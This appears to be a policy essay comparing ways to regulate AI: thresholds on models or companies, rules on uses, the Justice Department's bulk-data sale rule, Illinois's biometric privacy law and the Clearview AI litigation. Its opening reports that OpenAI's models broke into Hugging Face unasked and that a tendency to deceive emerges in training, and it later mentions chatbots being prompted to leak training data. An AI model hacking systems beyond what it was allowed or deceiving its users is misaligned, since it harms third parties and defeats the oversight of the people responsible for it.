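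Punishing harmful uses works badly when no user did anything wrong. Nobody asked OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, and no customer could have prevented it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more generally that a tendency to deceive arises in training and that users usually cannot detect it. A supporter of use rules can answer that Perault would also hold developers accountable when they break the law, and that the victim of a hack can sue. That answer is reasonable for losses a company can pay for, but much weaker for a disaster that kills thousands of people, and a law that applies only after the harm gives the government no warning. A revenue threshold such as California's $500 million already spares startups the heaviest duties.

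Rules on how AI is used can also be more burdensome than rules on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies whose AI systems affected decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed these documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. This criticism doesn't apply to Perault's proposal, which relies mostly on enforcing existing laws, but legislators who want to regulate uses often write new ones.

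The case for regulating models is that dangerous abilities first appear in them, and that a few developers can deal with those abilities on behalf of millions of users. The Institute for Law & AI argued in 2025 that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable to thresholds based on the developer. It accepts that any threshold will become obsolete, and recommends making the definitions quick to update. California has begun to do this with a yearly review, which must consider factors including whether developers can tell early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, Public.Law). But the review can only lead to a recommendation to the legislature, and algorithms may improve several times over while lawmakers debate it.

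An article in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release could cover every task, tool and setting, since some of the tools do not exist yet. It proposes evaluating AI continuously in real use, much as the law supervises drivers and doctors throughout their working lives. Continuous checks would catch problems that a single test missed, but they cannot replace testing an open-weight model before release, because nobody can recall the copies. A test that covers only some uses is still worthwhile. If it shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer has learned enough to withhold the weights.

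Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. Drugs, by contrast, do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to approve them one by one.

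A rule triggered by a company's annual spending covers risks that a rule on models would miss. A company might let a spy steal the algorithm behind its best model, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might use a model that it never sells to trade on financial markets. Two models could be dangerous only in combination, if one was a skilled agent and the other could explain how to make biological weapons. The trigger is also simple to apply. Anthropic now spends many times $1 billion a year on computing alone, so it would be covered however few operations it used to train each model.

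A small company with a very efficient method could still build something dangerous while spending far less. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of their law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require more legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the objection, because the less computation a capable model needs, the more companies can afford to train one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would reply that regulators should spend their limited time and expertise on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They also allow for mixed designs, in which training a large model triggers duties that cover the whole company.

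Several drafts already combine tests. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that sets no computation threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists research spending, revenue, market value and staff numbers alongside the 10²⁶ computation threshold. Combining tests makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by changing one number, but it also creates more disputes over how to calculate each number.

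Anton Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* rejects the premise, shared by many of these rules, that the law can treat an AI system like a car or a medicine and judge it by the harm it does. The abilities that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to criminals, and liability law gives a company no credit for the people it has helped. An autonomous AI agent may do things that neither its developer nor its user could foresee. Some harms also come from many products together. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone or app would have prevented it. Product rules also don't cover a developer's internal use of its models, and they don't deter a company that is losing a race and desperate enough to release an unsafe model and risk the fine.

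Leicht would have the law concentrate on what goes into AI, including the companies, the computing and the control of models. This approach tolerates some harms that regulators could prevent. He admits that there will be more scams, and says he has seen no way to stop them without stopping the technology. That is too pessimistic about narrow uses, since a bank can delay a suspicious payment, and a health regulator can test diagnostic software, without restricting the general model underneath. His objection to regulating uses is more convincing when a law tries to foresee every use of that general model, as he thinks the EU's AI Act does by adding rules for particular risks and industries to its rules for general-purpose models.

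## Writing a rule around the sale of data: lessons from data brokers

Regulators can restrict sales without predicting every use of a product if they specify which goods may not be sold to which buyers. The United States has had such a rule for personal data since April 2025. The Justice Department's Data Security Program bars American companies from selling large amounts of sensitive data about Americans to buyers linked to China, Russia or four other countries.

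Buying Americans' personal data from abroad used to be cheap and legal. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Duke University researchers posed as foreign customers and bought records on nearly 30,000 members of the US armed forces from data brokers. They paid 12 to 32 cents a record, so 30,000 records would cost $3,600 to $9,600. The records covered home addresses, health, religion and finances, and the researchers could pick out people living near a particular base. In April 2026, US Central Command confirmed reports that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf.

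### Which data, and how much of it

The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) contains the rule and the department's replies to critics. Most of the rule applies only to "bulk" data, and how much data counts as bulk depends on how sensitive it is.

| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers, within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
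| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | More than 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people |

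A dataset that mixes several kinds of data is subject to the lowest limit that applies to any of them. The limits also cover anonymised and encrypted data, because a buyer can often work out who the people are by combining datasets. They also reflect how much a small sample can reveal. The department noted that Meta needs a list of only 1,000 customers to find a far larger "lookalike" audience for an advertiser.

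Two kinds of data have no minimum quantity: location data from within government sites on a published list, and sensitive data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers. A broker that advertised the Duke files as military records could not sell even one of them to a Chinese company today.

The rule leaves out data that is lawfully public, but it can cover what a company computes from that data. In one of its examples, an American company has scraped photographs from social media, derived face scans from them, and wants to hire a project manager who lives in one of the six countries. The face scans are biometric data, so the rule restricts the hire. Clearview AI's database of faceprints, also made from public photographs, would raise the same issue.

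A buyer's request can make data sensitive. Suppose a Chinese company asks an American one for the hardware addresses of every device that has used the Wi-Fi at a fast-food restaurant inside a government building. The addresses alone reveal very little, but together with the request they show where each device has been, so the rule treats them as identifiers linked to location data. The limit is then 1,000 devices, as it is for location data, instead of the 100,000 people that applies to ordinary linked identifiers.

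### Which buyers and which deals

The six countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The restrictions cover their governments and "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries, foreigners who mainly live there, foreigners who work for those governments or companies, and anyone the Attorney General adds to a list. Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen in Ohio is an American buyer under the rule, and a Russian citizen who lives in France is usually free to buy.

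Foreign companies are also covered if covered persons own at least half of them, directly or through other firms. Suppose a resident of China owns half of company A, which owns all of B and C. If B owns 20 per cent of company D and C owns 30 per cent, D is covered because the two stakes add up to half. A seller therefore has to check who owns a customer, as well as its name and address.

The rule bans selling the data, licensing access to it, and similar commercial transfers. The ban applies to any American company, including an app maker that sells data about its own users. It also covers a website whose tracking pixel sends bulk data to a Chinese-owned social media app for advertising. The rule allows deals with suppliers, employees and investors if the American company follows federal security requirements designed to prevent access to the data. But the ban covers these deals too when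 they involve human genomes.

The wording does not cover gifts of data. An American researcher and a Chinese researcher may exchange bulk genetic data for a joint paper if neither side pays. The exchange would be illegal if a Chinese university gave the American a grant on condition of receiving the data. This gap matters because a company may hand over something valuable before it charges for it, as Clearview did when it gave police forces free trials.

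An American company may sell bulk data to a buyer in Germany, for example, only if the contract forbids reselling it to the six countries or covered persons. The seller must report any suspected breach within 14 days. The contract clause is weaker than the ban because the seller may never learn of a resale. The required wording also binds only the German company, so a Brazilian firm that bought the data from it would have made no such promise. The rule does separately ban deals set up to evade it.

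Since October 2025, companies that use the conditional route have needed a written compliance programme, a yearly certification by a responsible employee and a yearly independent audit. They must keep records for ten years. If a company rejects an offer to buy because the rule bans the sale, it must also report the offer within 14 days. These reports could show the government who is trying to buy, which it could not learn from completed sales alone.

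The 2025 rule sets a maximum civil penalty of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher. Wilful violations can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A set of 30,000 military records might have cost $9,600, and the maximum civil penalty for that sale would be about 38 times as much.

Several commenters asked the department to allow a sale when the people whose data was being sold had agreed to it. The department refused, because the danger comes from the combined effect of many individually reasonable choices. It compared the rule to export controls, which do not let a company decide for itself whether to send sensitive technology to an adversary.

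### Two small sales that add up

Suppose an American broker sells a Shanghai advertising firm the location histories of 600 American phones in March 2026, and none of the phones has been to a listed government site. The sale is legal because it is below the limit of 1,000 devices. Whether the firm can legally buy more depends on the details of the second sale.

| Second sale | Total that counts | Legal? |
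|---|---|---|
| 500 other phones in November 2026 | 1,100 | No |
| 400 other phones in November 2026 | 1,000 | Yes, because bulk means more than 1,000 |
| The same 600 phones in November 2026 | 600, if each phone counts once | Yes |
| 500 other phones in April 2027 | 500, because the first sale is over 12 months old | Yes |
| 500 other phones in November 2026, from a different broker | 500 | Yes |

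The broker has to keep a running total for each foreign buyer. The weakness of this method, shown in the last row, is that the rule adds up only sales between the same seller and buyer, so a buyer could get data on 1,000 phones from each of ten brokers and hold data on 10,000. The ban on evasion would apply if the brokers arranged this together, but if they acted separately, no single broker would see the pattern.

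### A chatbot that can repeat its training data

The rule already covers one kind of AI output. In one of its examples, the American subsidiary of a company based in one of the six countries trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data about Americans. The chatbot can reproduce people's health records if prompted in the right way, though disclosing the data is not its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The department treats the parent company's subscription as a banned sale of data.

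This follows from two definitions. "Access" includes the ability to obtain or read data, so the sale can be illegal even if the parent extracts no records. "Knowingly" covers what a company reasonably should have known as well as what it knew, so a company that never tests its chatbot for leaks is taking a risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers might avoid looking for dangerous abilities is less serious under this standard, although nobody yet knows how much testing a court would expect.

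The department added that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give access to the data behind it. A developer that removed the health records before training, or prevented users from extracting them, could probably sell the same subscription. A rule on sales can therefore change how a company builds a model, but only if the company wants to sell it to covered buyers.

In a second example, an online gambling company uses bulk personal identifiers to train an algorithm that finds impulsive users, and the algorithm may reveal those identifiers. Another company's American subsidiary obtains a licence to the algorithm and passes it to its parent in one of the six countries so that the parent can recover the identifiers. This is an illegal evasion, even though the parties call the deal a software licence.

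Both examples concern data that went into a model and can come out again. They do not cover a model that infers new information about people, such as a likely illness based on their purchases. The examples are also only illustrations, and under the regulation's terms they cannot change its meaning.

### Three other ways to control data sales

Congress passed a narrower ban in April 2024, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act. It took effect that June, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, according to Biometric Update's *US DOJ issues final rule on foreign access to Americans' PII*. The Act prohibits data brokers from transferring sensitive data about identifiable Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or entities they control. It applies to any amount of data, and a 20 per cent ownership stake is enough to count as control.

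Each law covers sales that the other does not. A broker that sold one diabetic's medical record to a company in Moscow would break the Act but not the Justice Department's rule. A fitness app that sold the same company location data from 5,000 of its users' phones would break the rule but not the Act, because the Act applies only to companies selling data they did not collect directly. The Act is easier to apply to a single sale because it does not depend on how many people's data is sold, but a seller can more easily avoid it by calling itself something other than a broker.

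California instead makes the trade visible and lets people opt out of it. Brokers must register with the state each year. In these filings, 33 brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, foreign actors linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in 2025, according to Licata. Some of these transfers may have been too small or of the wrong kind to fall under the federal bans, so the filings don't prove 33 violations, but they would give investigators a place to start.

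Under California's Delete Act, a resident can send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Brokers have had to process the requests since August 2026, checking for new ones at least every 45 days. The fine is $200 per request for each day of delay, so a broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. But the request does not apply to companies that collected the data directly from the person, or to copies that a broker has already sold.

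Licata argues that privacy rights of this kind cannot protect national security, because an adversary can buy thousands of records in bulk regardless of what any one person chooses. He is right about deletion requests, which help only the people who send them. His argument is less fair to the registry, since his own evidence of sales to foreign actors comes from it.

The FTC has also acted against location brokers one at a time, using its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024 it announced an order barring X-Mode Social, which had renamed itself Outlogic, from selling location data about sensitive places such as clinics and churches. The company also had to destroy its old location data and any products made from it, unless it got people's consent, deidentified the data or made it non-sensitive. The FTC announced similar orders against Gravy Analytics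 and Mobilewalla that December.

An order like this covers derived products, which a ban on selling the original records might miss. This coverage could matter a good deal for AI, because a broker might delete its database but keep a model trained on it. However, each order binds only the company it names, and only after the FTC has investigated.

### What enforcement has shown

There is little evidence yet about how well the Data Security Program works. In autumn 2025 Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Data Transfer Rule Gives In-House Counsel Few Guideposts* reported that the program had no test cases. A May 2026 version of the Justice Department's *Data Security* page listed guidance and compliance documents but no cases, licences or companies added to the list of covered persons. In August 2026 Licata wrote that the program had "largely remained inert" since its launch, and urged the department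 to bring the first civil cases and issue the licences and opinions that companies were waiting for.

The administration requested no money in its 2027 budget for the program, which the department had estimated would cost about $15 million a year to run. A comparable Treasury program that restricts American investment abroad is authorized to spend $150 million a year. Licata helped build the data program, so he has a reason to want it funded, but the comparison doesn't depend on his opinion.

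The rule has still affected companies. Licata describes firms mapping their data, auditing it and limiting foreign suppliers' access to it. CeleSq's *The Bulk Sensitive Data Rule* (2026), an announcement for a legal seminar, noted that the rule began to appear in lawsuits about marketing data in autumn 2025. Neither source gives figures for how many companies comply or how many sales have stopped, so it is unclear whether foreign buyers have given up or found other sellers.

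Drafters should be careful about treating the program as a success. Its detailed definitions answer many practical questions, but its implementing document is more than 700 pages long, and small firms need someone to answer the questions that remain. An official who can give a company a quick, reliable answer may prevent more bad sales than a high maximum fine would.

### The buyer these rules leave out

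The Justice Department's rule exempts the official business of the US government and does not cover sales between Americans. The FTC's order against Gravy Analytics also made an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses. An American agency can therefore buy much of the data that a Chinese company cannot.

The government can often buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read this decision as requiring a warrant for data it bought commercially.

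Suppose an agency buys a file of phone locations with no names in it. Software can find where each phone is kept overnight, and property records may show who lives there. The phone's weekday location suggests an employer, and other stops may reveal a clinic, a mosque or a union office. Browsing and shopping records with the same advertising identifier add more detail. A language model can then summarize all of this, along with the person's public posts.

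The first steps in analyzing brokered data don't require advanced AI. In justifying the rule, the Justice Department described how journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a broker and built movement profiles of tens of thousands of national security and military officials. The journalists could use these profiles to work out the officials' names, homes, workplaces and hobbies. Without advanced AI, however, people still have to read the results, which limits how many lives an agency can examine closely. AI removes much of that limit, so an agency could ask for a profile of everyone in the file.

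This possibility was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

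The word "lawful" mattered because buying data is generally legal. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not have ruled that out.

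The administration responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. On 27 August the court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The court also noted that the department could still choose another supplier, so the ruling did not protect anyone from surveillance.

Anthropic's restriction was a private rule on a sale, with the usual weaknesses. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Defense Department used the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. One seller's refusal achieves little when the buyer can get a similar product from a competitor.

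A warrant requirement would bind government buyers no matter who sold the data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Montana enacted its own limit on government purchases of data in 2025.

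Such a law does not need a bulk threshold, because it can protect a single person's records. But it would not be enough to prevent AI surveillance, because an agency could still use a model to analyze records it already held or had legally collected another way, unless lawmakers also restricted that analysis.

### What carries over to AI outputs

Several parts of the Data Security Program would work in a rule on AI outputs. A drafter could define access by what the buyer can get from a model, as in the chatbot example. The ownership test could apply to customers of AI companies, and the conditional route could let a risky customer use a model under extra security. The Wi-Fi example is useful too, because a customer's prompt often determines whether an answer is dangerous. For example, a list of common chemicals is harmless until the request explains what the customer wants to make.

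The resale clause carries over less well to AI outputs. It forbids passing on "the same data", but a customer can rewrite a model's answer or use it to train another model, then sell the result, which is no longer the same data. The program's subject matter is also too narrow for most AI risks, because it excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including most computer code and scientific instructions. For this reason, *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher 2026) proposes extending the program to AI training data, although the Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials, limits how far rules under the same statute can go.

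Counting people is the hardest part of a data broker rule to adapt to AI models. A broker sells a fixed file, so the people in it can be counted before the sale. A model produces new records whenever a customer asks. Suppose a Chinese insurer pays for an American model that estimates people's health from their shopping, and uploads the purchases of 200 different Americans a day. After 50 days the model has returned estimates for 10,000 people, which is the limit for health data. If the estimates count as health data, the first new person on day 51 puts the total over the limit.

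The seller could keep that count if each request included a name. But the insurer could replace the names with codes, and the seller would not know whether two codes belonged to the same person. It might not even know that the shoppers were American. It is also unclear whether this is a transfer of personal data, since the insurer already had the purchase records and the American company never held a health record.

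A drafter could instead count everyone the model could produce a record about, just as the chatbot example looks at what users could extract. That works for a chatbot trained on a known set of patients. But for a general model that can estimate the health of anyone whose shopping data a customer supplies, the number has no upper limit. Every sale to a covered buyer would then be a bulk sale, so the threshold would have no purpose.

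For the most dangerous outputs, it may be better to follow the rule's treatment of military data, which has no minimum because one record may be enough to do harm. One set of working instructions for a nerve agent may be enough too. The drafter would not have to set a minimum quantity, but would have to define the forbidden output clearly enough for the seller to check each answer before sending it.

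## Writing a ban on selling derived data that people can enforce in court

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data depends on federal officials to bring cases, and there is little sign that they have. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) instead lets people sue companies that mishandle data computed from their faces, hands, eyes or voices. One of its clauses bans the sale of that data outright.

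### What the act forbids

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, as well as information based on any of these that a company uses to identify someone. It excludes photographs, but a company that may lawfully keep a picture can still break the law by scanning the face in it. Clearview AI argued that the exclusion protected its database because the database was built from photographs. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*.

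Three clauses matter most for sales:

| Clause | What a company may not do with biometric data | Does consent make it legal? |
|---|---|---|
| 15(b) | Collect it, buy it or otherwise obtain it | Yes, if the company first explains its purpose and how long it will keep the data, and gets a written release |
| 15(c) | Sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from it | No |
| 15(d) | Disclose it | Yes. The company may also disclose it to complete a payment the person asked for, or when a law, warrant or subpoena requires it |

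Section 15(b) applies to buyers as well as collectors, so a company that buys a file of strangers' faceprints needs a signature from every person in it, which it could almost never get. Section 15(c) prohibits the seller from selling the file even if everyone in it signs. The legislature made the rules this strict because a person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a face.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. A person who can prove larger losses can claim those instead. The fixed sums matter because few people could prove their losses from a copied faceprint. If the person wins, the company also pays their legal fees, and a judge can order it to change its conduct.

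The act exempts government agencies, contractors while they work for a state or local agency, and banks covered by the federal financial privacy law. A company can therefore do things for a police force that the act would forbid it to do for a shop.

### What "otherwise profit" means

Almost any business that uses biometric data hopes to profit from it, so how much section 15(c) covers depends on its last few words. Courts interpreted those words in a group of cases about Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM made by computing facial scans from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents who had uploaded pictures to Flickr, sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google for obtaining the dataset without their permission.

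Vance and Janecyk argued that Microsoft had profited by using the scans to make its face recognition products more accurate and so more valuable. Microsoft replied that only payment for the data itself counted. In *Vance v. Microsoft Corporation* (2021), Judge James Robart of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected both readings. He applied a standard rule of interpretation, under which a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things that resemble the rest of the list. Selling, leasing and trading all mean giving something to another party in return for something of value, so a company "otherwise profits" only if it gives someone access to the biometric data and gets a benefit in return, which need not be money.

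Robart also reasoned that if section 15(c) banned every profitable use of biometric data, as the plaintiffs read it, no company could sell a fingerprint time clock, even one developed entirely with data from volunteers. Developers need somebody's biometric data to build any product that recognises faces or fingerprints, and the section has no exception for consent. The legislature had not tried to abolish such products and had wanted people to feel safe using them.

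The claim against Microsoft failed because buyers of improved software do not receive anyone's scan. In *Vance et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, Robart (2021) applied the same test to Amazon's Rekognition service and let the claim proceed. Rekognition lets customers compare a new face with known ones, so it was plausible that Amazon was selling access to the underlying data. He relied on an earlier case against Motorola Solutions, whose customers could search a database of faces, a product that could not have existed without the biometric data.

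In October 2022 the court gave judgment for both Amazon and Microsoft, finding too little evidence that the relevant conduct had taken place in Illinois. According to the law firm Willkie (2022), both companies had evaluated the dataset and decided not to use it. Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data* reported that a California judge in the case against Google dismissed the claim under section 15(c) but kept the claim that Google had obtained the data without consent.

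Robart's test fits the wording of the act, but it leaves a large gap for AI. Suppose one company sells a million faceprints, and another trains a model on the same faceprints and sells access to the model. The second company might earn more from the data, but section 15(c) would apply to it only if customers could get at the faceprints through the model. The Justice Department made a similar distinction in its example of a chatbot that could repeat health records.

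Section 15(b) fills part of the gap, because the second company needed written consent before it obtained the faceprints. That duty applies when a company collects data, whether or not it sells anything. If drafters want a ban on sales to cover trained models, they have to say so in the ban. The ban would then need an exception for people who agreed to the training, or it would prohibit Robart's time clock.

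### Who can take a sale to court

A right to sue is useful only if a court will hear the case. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and it is hard to say how a market in faceprints has injured a particular person. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had broken section 15(c) but claimed no further injury. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that this was not enough for a federal case. This suited the plaintiffs, because the ruling returned the case to the Illinois court where they had filed it before Clearview moved it to federal court.

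The judges in *Thornley* also described section 15(c) as a ban on operating a market in biometric data, and compared it to laws against selling migratory birds. Such laws remove the reward for obtaining the banned item. This supports Robart's view that the clause covers trade in the data, not every product built with it.

Suing is easier in Illinois state courts because the state's Supreme Court decided in 2019 that a person can sue over a violation without proving any other harm. But a company can often move a large class action to federal court, and some plaintiffs choose to sue there. In June 2025 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a section 15(c) claim against Candid Color Systems, a photography marketing company, because the graduates who sued had not described a particular injury. The court dismissed only part of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Candid Color Systems Narrows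 Privacy Suit Over Graduation Photos* (2025).

Claims about collection have done better. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let graduates sue as a class over a ceremony photographer's use of face recognition to find each graduate's pictures and offer them for sale, according to Mealey's *Illinois Graduate Class Certified In BIPA Case Against Ceremony Photographer* (2026). These plaintiffs object to the scanning. People can easily show that a company scanned their faces, but sales of derived data usually happen out of sight.

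The suit against Photobucket, a photo-hosting site, concerns a sale more directly. In 2024 the company emailed people with old accounts to ask whether they wanted to keep them. Anyone who clicked a link, even to delete the account, had to go through new terms of service. *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Photobucket then claimed the right to sell or otherwise profit from the biometric data of users who did not opt out within 45 days. Under section 15(c), no Illinois user could have given it that right. The plaintiffs accused Photobucket of illegally using more than 13 billion photographs to train AI systems. The company said it had not gone ahead with the AI plan.

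In March 2026 a federal judge in Colorado ruled that the plaintiffs could seek a court order against Photobucket but not damages. He sent part of one woman's case to arbitration because she had not opted out of terms introduced 13 years after she last logged in. He paused everything else and has not decided whether the sale would be legal.

If Photobucket sold only photographs, BIPA might not help much, because the act excludes photographs. The buyer would need written releases once it computed face scans, but a developer that trains an image generator may never compute any. Similarly, the act covers voiceprints but does not mention recordings, so a company might be able to sell recordings for training a speech model as long as nobody extracts a voiceprint. A ban meant for AI training data would have to cover the photographs and recordings themselves.

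### How much a violation costs

The act allows a winning plaintiff to recover damages "for each violation", and for years it was unclear whether that meant each person or each scan. Suppose a company, without getting written releases, makes 10,000 workers scan a fingerprint when they arrive and leave. After 250 working days, each worker has made 500 scans.

| How the court counts | Negligent, at $1,000 | Intentional or reckless, at $5,000 |
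|---|---|---|
| Every scan | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| One recovery per person | $10 million | $50 million |

The Illinois Supreme Court took the approach in the first row in *Cothron v. White Castle*, decided in February 2023. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay records. The court held that the company broke the law again with every scan. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The court said that trial courts could award less, and suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

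In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. It did not specify whether the limit applied to cases already in court. The Seventh Circuit settled this for federal courts on 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad*. DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that three judges unanimously reversed the lower courts and applied the new limit to pending cases. In the example, a $5 billion claim would shrink to $10 million. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) adds that the ruling strengthens companies' argument that judges may award even less than the fixed sums. Illinois courts could still disagree, because federal rulings on the meaning of Illinois law do not bind them.

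The amendment helps employers more than sellers. For unlawful disclosures, it allows one recovery per person for each recipient. If a company gave the faceprints of 10,000 people to 50 customers without consent, it could still owe $500 million (10,000 × 50 × $1,000). The limit does not mention section 15(c), so it is unclear how a court would count repeated sales to the same buyer.

Counting buyers is a sensible way to set damages in a rule on sales, because each new buyer of a faceprint is another company that can misuse it or lose it to a thief. The tenth scan of a worker's thumb, by contrast, does the worker almost no extra harm. The penalty therefore grows with the spread of the data, without bankrupting a firm for repeated scans at its time clocks. Even after the amendment, lawyers have reason to bring large cases. In June 2026 a federal judge certified three classes of iPhone users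 who say Apple collected their biometric data through its Photos app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026).

### What Clearview AI may still sell

Clearview sells searches of its faceprint database, so its product resembles Rekognition more than Microsoft's improved software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups representing survivors of domestic violence, sex workers and undocumented immigrants sued it in Illinois in May 2020. They argued that a stalker or an abusive former partner could use such a tool to find someone. The parties' settlement took effect by court order on 11 May 2022.

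The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* limits the customers who may search the database, as the table shows.

| Customer or product | After the settlement |
|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States | No access, unless BIPA's exemptions or consent rules allow it |
| State and local agencies in Illinois, including police | No access for five years |
| Private companies in Illinois | No access for five years, even where BIPA would allow it |
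| Federal agencies, and police in other states | No restriction |
| The face-matching algorithm without the database | No restriction |

The ban covers both free and paid access, which closes the gap that Clearview's trial accounts had exposed. The company also agreed to stop giving trials to individual officers without their employers' approval. For five years, it must filter out photographs whose location data links them to Illinois. Illinois residents can also upload a picture of themselves to block their faces from search results, though this means giving Clearview another photograph.

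Clearview agreed to delete the faceprints it had made before it stopped selling to private customers, but it could compute them again while working for the government, because BIPA exempts government contractors. According to the settlement, Clearview would do this or already had. The deletion therefore meant some extra computing but left its product intact. Clearview admitted no fault, and the settlement left its free speech defence undecided.

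Both sides claimed victory. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* pointed to the permanent national ban, obtained under an Illinois statute. Clearview AI quoted its lawyer Lee Wolosky as saying, "Clearview will make no changes to its current business model". The company had indeed already stopped selling searches to private customers, but the order prevented it from starting again.

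Other plaintiffs wanted compensation for everyone in the database, which meant nearly anyone with a picture online. Clearview could not pay so many people. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* describes a negotiation memo that attributed this to the company's dependence on investors and on government contracts that had dried up. The ACLU settlement had also cut off its private sales. The lawyers therefore agreed that the plaintiffs would receive a 23 per cent stake in Clearview instead of cash, and a federal judge approved the deal in March 2025.

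The deal would have given the victims an interest in the success of the business they were suing. Their stake could pay out if the company went public or somebody bought it. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue over a set period, or sell the stake to a third party. All three options would probably bring in more if Clearview sold more searches. The deal did not stop Clearview from collecting faces. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed it, partly because they thought it did too little to prevent future harm, The Record reported.

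On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval, but for a different reason. Residents of a few states stood to receive far more than everyone else, so the national group and the state groups had needed separate representatives (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*). The judges saw no inherent problem with paying people in shares or with leaving out an order to change the company's conduct, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. The parties could therefore bring back a similar deal with different representatives.

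### Orders to delete a model

None of these settlements made Clearview give up its algorithm, but the FTC has made other companies delete theirs. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used faces from its customers' pictures to develop face recognition software, which it sold to businesses. It did not give those businesses the pictures, so section 15(c) would probably not have applied under Robart's test. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition, and in 2021 ordered it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with their photographs, as well as the faceprints of users who had not agreed to them.

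The FTC has used this remedy in other industries. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them, and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

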